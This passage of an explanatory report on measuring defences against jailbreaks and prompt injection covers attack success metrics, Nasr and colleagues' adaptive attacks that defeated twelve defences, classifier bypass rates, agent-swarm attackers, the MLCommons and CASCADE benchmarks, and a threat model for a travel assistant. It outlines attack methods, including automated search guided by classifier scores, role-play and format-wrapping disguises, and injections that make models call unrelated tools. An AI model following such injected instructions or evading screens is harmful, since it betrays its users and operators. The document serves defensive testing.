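$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\mathrm{avg}} = \frac{1}{|D|\,N}\sum_{d}\sum_{n} I(Q_{d,n}) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{@N} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d}\max_{n} I(Q_{d,n})$$

Here $D$ is the set of forbidden goals, $N$ is the number of attempts at each, and $I$ is 1 if attempt $n$ at goal $d$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose testers try 100 goals 15 times each, and succeed exactly once on 60 of them. The first formula gives 60 successes in 1,500 attempts, or 4%, which is the success rate for an attacker who tries once. The second gives 60%, the rate for an attacker who makes 15 attempts at each goal. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that many evaluations let each attack keep its original search settings, so a method can look better than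 others because it made more attempts.

Tests with fixed and adaptive attacks still produced different results in 2026. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) recorded the most successful attack of each kind against each of several defences. With one small open model, the success rate of these attacks averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks reached a 50% success rate against some of the defences that had looked best against fixed attacks, so an operator who chose a defence by its fixed-attack score could have chosen badly.

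An operator can run the fixed and adaptive tests together, because the first round of an adaptive test can serve as the fixed one. In the adaptive version of *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages, each injection is first tried as written. If it fails, a language model uses the agent's response to revise it, and repeats this until the injection succeeds or the attempts run out.

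### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In the best-known demonstration of the gap, published in October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 recent defences with methods adjusted to each one. The reported attack success rates for many of these defences had been near zero.

They defined three levels of access: the model's full internals, its outputs with the scores behind them, or only the final text or label. They also used four methods of attack:

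- Gradient methods calculate which changes of wording would bring the model closer to a forbidden answer. They need the model's internals, and the researchers found them unreliable on language models.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding attempts that come closer to success. For each example, the attacker ran 32 sessions of five attempts.
- Automated search keeps a pool of attacks. A language model rewrites the promising ones, a second model grades the results from 1 to 10, and the cycle repeats for up to 800 queries.
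- People attacked the defences in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

| Kind of defence | Defences | Success rate of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording added to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% against each |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on example attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% against each |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
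| Screening classifiers | Protect AI, Prompt Guard 2, Model Armor | Over 90% against each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A check that relies on a secret | DataSentinel | Every case |
| | MELON | 95%, for an attacker who knows the design |

The rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Testing with a fixed set of attacks can greatly understate how vulnerable a defence is. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that the attacks supplied with AgentDojo, a benchmark for assistants that use tools, succeeded 2% of the time. The search raised that to 96% on the same benchmark.

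The most relevant results are for the screening classifiers. The researchers put each one in front of several models and ran 80 AgentDojo scenarios, first with a fixed attack template and then with the search.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | Median queries to succeed | GPT-5 Mini: fixed | GPT-5 Mini: search | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% | 74% |
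| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 21 | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% | 39% |

The GPT-5 Mini columns show the weakness of a fixed test most clearly. The template never worked on that model, so its success rate was 0% with or without a classifier. The search, however, succeeded in 75% of scenarios when there was no defence. An operator who had tested only with the template could have bought any of these products and credited it with stopping an attack that already failed without it.

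PIGuard gave the most protection, but it nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed. Protect AI also nearly halved that number and gave much less protection. The researchers had to leave out some scenarios for Protect AI, so its 81% on GPT-5 Mini doesn't mean that it helped the attacker. Nasr and colleagues doubt whether the modest resistance they saw would last if engineers adjusted the classifiers to an acceptable false positive rate.

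The headline rates also depend on the model behind the screen. The search succeeded more often against every classifier with Gemini 2.5 Pro than with GPT-5 Mini, where its success rate ranged from 49% to 81%. The researchers expect that a larger budget would raise the lower figures too, but they didn't test this.

The researchers left out defences that commit the assistant to a plan before it reads any outside content, because an injection would then be certain to fail in most of their scenarios. Such defences suit only some tasks. A plan made in advance would probably work for a question about check-in times, but not for a request to deal with whatever is in the inbox.

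### How much the attackers could see

The automated search received the classifier's verdict and confidence score after every attempt. A service that returns only a refusal reveals much less, so the search's success rates against the four classifiers apply to an attacker who is better informed than the travel assistant's customer. But if the company uses a published classifier, the customer can run a copy and see the scores himself.

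Human contestants didn't have the scores, and they didn't know whether a defence was in place or which model they were attacking. They still produced 123 successful injections against the classifiers even in the strictest setting. Unlike a stranger sending email, though, they could watch the assistant's reasoning and tool calls as it worked. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) later measured how much seeing the reasoning helps an automated attacker. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 61% of attacks when the attacker could read its reasoning, compared with 73% when the attacker couldn't.

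The contest and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in each. This comparison favours people, since hundreds of them may have tried a scenario that the search attempted once. Of the three contestants who tried all 29, one succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. So an operator can't assume that an automated tool will find every attack a crowd would, although a good tool may already match most individuals.

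The contest's success rates per submission are harder to use. For five of the six models tested with Prompt Guard, submissions succeeded more often with the classifier than without it. The classifier is very unlikely to have helped the attackers. More likely, different people tried the two versions, and some were beginners or sent the same thing repeatedly.

### Whether an unlimited budget is a fair test

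A provider could object that these tests overstate its risk, because a real attacker pays for queries and loses accounts, whereas the researchers assumed an attacker with ample computing power who is never banned. For example, with MELON in place, the share of successful submissions on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. The contest's rates are noisy, but if that drop is roughly right, a provider that closes accounts would benefit from MELON even though people eventually got past it.

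Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to learn whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, they assume a well-informed attacker with plenty of computing power, so that the result doesn't depend on the attacker's limitations. Some systems are secure because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has, but the researchers don't want to call a defence secure in this sense if a cluster of rented processors can defeat it in a day.

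That is a good reason for the way they tested, but it leaves the provider's question about cost open. Their data partly answer it. Where the search beat Prompt Guard on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed 21 queries. If every failure raised a flag and the provider closed accounts after three flags, an attacker would use up six accounts and succeed on the seventh. For PIGuard's 46 queries, he would need 16 accounts. Needing that many would deter a casual customer, but not somebody with a supply of cheap accounts. *Chatter Attack* (2026), a study of prompts that waste a server's computing power, similarly found that the benefit of banning accounts largely disappeared when the attacker rotated them.

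Bans matter even less for the hotel email, because the stranger can rehearse on his own imitation of the assistant, where the provider won't see his failed attempts. A test that allows many attempts is therefore close to realistic for indirect injections. For jailbreaks, the operator should also test with the number of attempts that its bans allow.

Nasr and colleagues call classifiers "a useful—but limited—component of a broader defense strategy", because they are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers.

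### Stronger models and stronger attackers

The models in that study are now old, and current ones resist such attacks much better. Kurakin and colleagues write that fixed injections stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. By autumn 2026, attacks that people had written for Gray Swan's public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

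They then tested whether a better attacker would change the results. Eight teams of two AI agents searched for injections, sharing notes and copying one another's best attempts, with up to 320 queries for each of 100 scenarios. In each scenario, the agents tried to make the model use a specific tool unrelated to the user's request. When Google's Gemini 4 Argon ran the attacking agents, a second copy of Gemini 4 Argon withstood 87% of the attacks after 150 queries and 66% after all 320. Three open models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash) withstood about 1%.

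Gemini 4 Argon withstood every attack for 150 queries when the attacker was any of three weaker Gemini models, so a tester who had only those models could have reported perfect resistance. A test result therefore needs to include the attacker's identity and the number of attempts, and it goes out of date when a better attacker becomes available.

Google switched off the defences outside the model, so these figures don't measure a complete service. The goals were also mostly harmless, such as logging somebody's blood pressure, and a model might resist more if the action looked dangerous. In a smaller test with Google's external defences on, a weaker attacking model succeeded against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries.

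### MLCommons: one prompt, with and without a disguise

Many attackers don't search at all, and two evaluations from 2026 cover such attackers. In the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, the attacker sends one prompt. Maple and colleagues sent each request to each model twice, once plainly and once disguised, to separate the effect of the disguise from the harmfulness of the request.

To choose the requests, they ran a public collection of about 12,000 prompts through 12 models and kept those that at least two models had answered unsafely, as evidence that the request could produce harmful output. Within each of 11 categories of harm, they then kept the 75 prompts that the most models had answered safely, so that there were safe answers for a jailbreak to turn unsafe. Two people picked 24 of these from each category, 264 in all. The benchmark applied 12 published jailbreak methods, and the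 results cover 11.

The main measure is the resilience gap:

$$\mathrm{RG} = \mathrm{NVR}_{\text{baseline}} - \mathrm{NVR}_{\text{attack}}$$

Across eight open-weight models, the share of answers that violated the safety standard rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for disguised ones.

| Category | Unsafe answers, plain | Unsafe answers, disguised | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
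| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

Models refused plain requests about violent crime and weapons most reliably, but disguising the requests weakened refusals most in those categories. A provider that tested only plain requests would have thought itself safest in them. Role-play and ready-made templates were the most effective attacks, producing unsafe answers to 35.7% of prompts, followed by requests wrapped in a structured format, at 32.8%. Encodings, small edits and direct orders to ignore the rules had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%.

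Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to disguised requests than to plain ones. They may have failed to decode the disguised requests, or detected the disguise and refused because of it. The benchmark can't separate these explanations. An operator who uses the paired design to test a screen could add to each pair a harmless request in the same disguise. If the screen blocks the harmless request too, it is reacting to the disguise.

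The automated judge is another source of doubt. On a set of answers labelled by people, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The second rate can't hold for the benchmark as a whole, because the judge flagged only 18.65% of the answers to disguised requests. At the higher rate, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of them even if all were safe. Presumably the benchmark contains many more plain refusals than the labelled set, and these are easy to judge. The published error rates therefore can't be used to correct the results, and small differences between models deserve little weight.

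In the 2025 version of the benchmark, MLCommons found that all 39 models did worse under attack than in the ordinary safety test. The newer version used different models, prompts and judges, so its result isn't evidence of progress.

The design excludes attackers who make more than one attempt, as well as multi-message conversations, images, assistants with tools and attempts to extract the system prompt. Cisco, which sells AI security products, argues that single-message benchmarks of this kind systematically understate the risk from persistent attackers, and its own multi-message results support that for most of the models it tested. MLCommons keeps its attack prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. This keeps the fixed set useful for longer, but the prompts still don't change in response to the system being tested.

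### CASCADE: fixed attacks on layers of defence

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* compares ways of combining defences. It assumes the attacker is a user with black-box access who can make several attempts, each limited to a single message. The study covers 19 attacks and 15 defences of three kinds: guards that screen the prompt, methods that rewrite or add to the prompt, and guards that screen the answer.

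The researchers first ran all the attacks on six undefended models. Attacks of the same type had the same limit, between 5 and 80 queries per forbidden goal, so none had the advantage of more attempts. The researchers then tested the defences against five of the most effective attacks. A single guard screening the prompt cut successful attacks by between 19% (a perplexity filter) and 80% (WildGuard), and combinations of guards did better. Rewriting the prompt cut successful attacks by at most about 31%.

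| Recommended combination | Fewer successful attacks: older models | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Harmless prompts refused | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two prompt guards, a change to the prompt, three answer guards | 97.4% | 100% | 96.3% | 7.6–8.0% | 2.16 s |
| Two prompt guards, two answer guards | 94.6% | 92.3% | 96.1% | 7.2–8.0% | 0.48 s |
| Two prompt guards, one of them different | 86.7% | 90.4% | 84.8% | 1.2% | None |

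These are relative reductions. If an attack worked on 80 of 100 goals without a defence, a cut of 97.4% would leave about two. The refusals were measured on 250 harmless prompts chosen to look harmful, so harmless prompts in ordinary traffic should be refused less often. The last combination replaces one of the prompt guards with another, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of screening the answer. The second combination refused at least six times as many of the 250 harmless prompts as the last one. Its reduction in successful attacks was about 11 percentage points larger on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but only about two points larger on GPT-5.4-mini.

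The researchers took the attacks from earlier papers and chose them by how well they worked on models with no defences. They acknowledge that this method could miss attacks aimed at a particular guard. They also avoided the strongest commercial models, on which the attacks had almost never worked in trial runs. The study leaves out multi-message jailbreaks and injections through outside content.

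Prompt Guard alone cut successful attacks by 54% in this study, whereas in Nasr and colleagues' tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro it lowered the success rate only from 100% to 94%. Part of the difference may come from comparing jailbreaks with injections, but much of it is probably because the attacker in Nasr's tests could see the classifier's score and rewrite the prompt to evade it. The 54% is the better guide for an operator worried about customers who paste prompts from a forum, but it would be reckless to rely on it against a stranger who sends injected instructions by email.

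### A threat model for the travel assistant

Xu and colleagues state their threat model under four headings: what the attacker wants, what the attacker can do, what the defender can do, and what the study assumes away. Yin and colleagues also list attacks outside their scope. The travel company can use the same headings. The numbers below are assumptions for the example.

The company wants to stop the customer who asks for passport instructions and the stranger who tries to get other people's travel documents. Either may know the whole system prompt, which classifier the company uses and how it works. The customer can write anything over many messages and has up to 15 accounts. The stranger can send any number of emails and can test his attacks first on his own account or on an imitation of the system.

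The company's screen receives the whole conversation, every email labeled with its source, and every action the model proposes. Ordinary code enforces the refund limit and asks the customer to confirm before any document is sent out. The statement doesn't cover stolen customer passwords, dishonest employees or false information in emails, such as a wrong check-in time.

Each assumption in the threat model that limits the attacker or credits the defence with a strength needs a test that could prove it wrong. Pessimistic assumptions don't, because the company loses little if an attacker knows less than assumed.

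| Assumption | Test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the system prompt wins a customer nothing of value | Give testers the prompt and ask them to obtain a refund above the limit | One such refund |
| A customer gets at most 45 failed attempts, three on each of 15 accounts | Staff open accounts with different cards and phone numbers, and send prompts that the screen should flag | A 46th attempt, or a 16th account |
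| A customer can't tell whether the screen or the model refused him | Testers sort a mixed set of refusals by wording and delay | They sort them clearly better than chance |
| Within 45 attempts, he does not get usable passport instructions | People and AI attackers revise their prompts after each refusal, up to the limit | One answer that an expert judges usable |
| The stranger learns nothing from a failed email | Send test emails from outside and watch for automatic replies, receipts or loaded images | Any signal that depends on what the assistant did |
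| No document leaves without the customer's confirmation | Replace the model with a program that always tries to send one | One document sent |
| At most one customer in 20 confirms without reading | Show volunteers staged requests with a wrong address | Clearly more than 5% approve |
| The screen blocks at most 0.1% of harmless messages | Run it on real traffic without blocking, and have people read what it flags | A clearly higher rate |

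The test that replaces the model starts from the worst case, in which an injection has completely succeeded, and checks whether the rest of the application is still secure. It needs no attack prompts, so it takes less work than searching for injections, and its result doesn't depend on how clever the testers are.

The passport test needs to be repeated, because one tester's failure is weak evidence that the next will fail. If 60 independent campaigns of 45 attempts each all fail, the company can say with 95% confidence that a similar attacker would succeed in less than about 5% of campaigns. This follows from the rule of three, which FAR.AI's cost estimates also used. Sixty campaigns by one person relying on one trick would be much weaker evidence.

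A fixed set is still useful for catching old attacks that have started working again. The company can run one every time the provider updates the model or somebody retrains the classifier. It should repeat the adaptive tests after any change to the assistant's tools, and when attackers can rent a much better model than the one its testers used, even if nothing at the company has changed.
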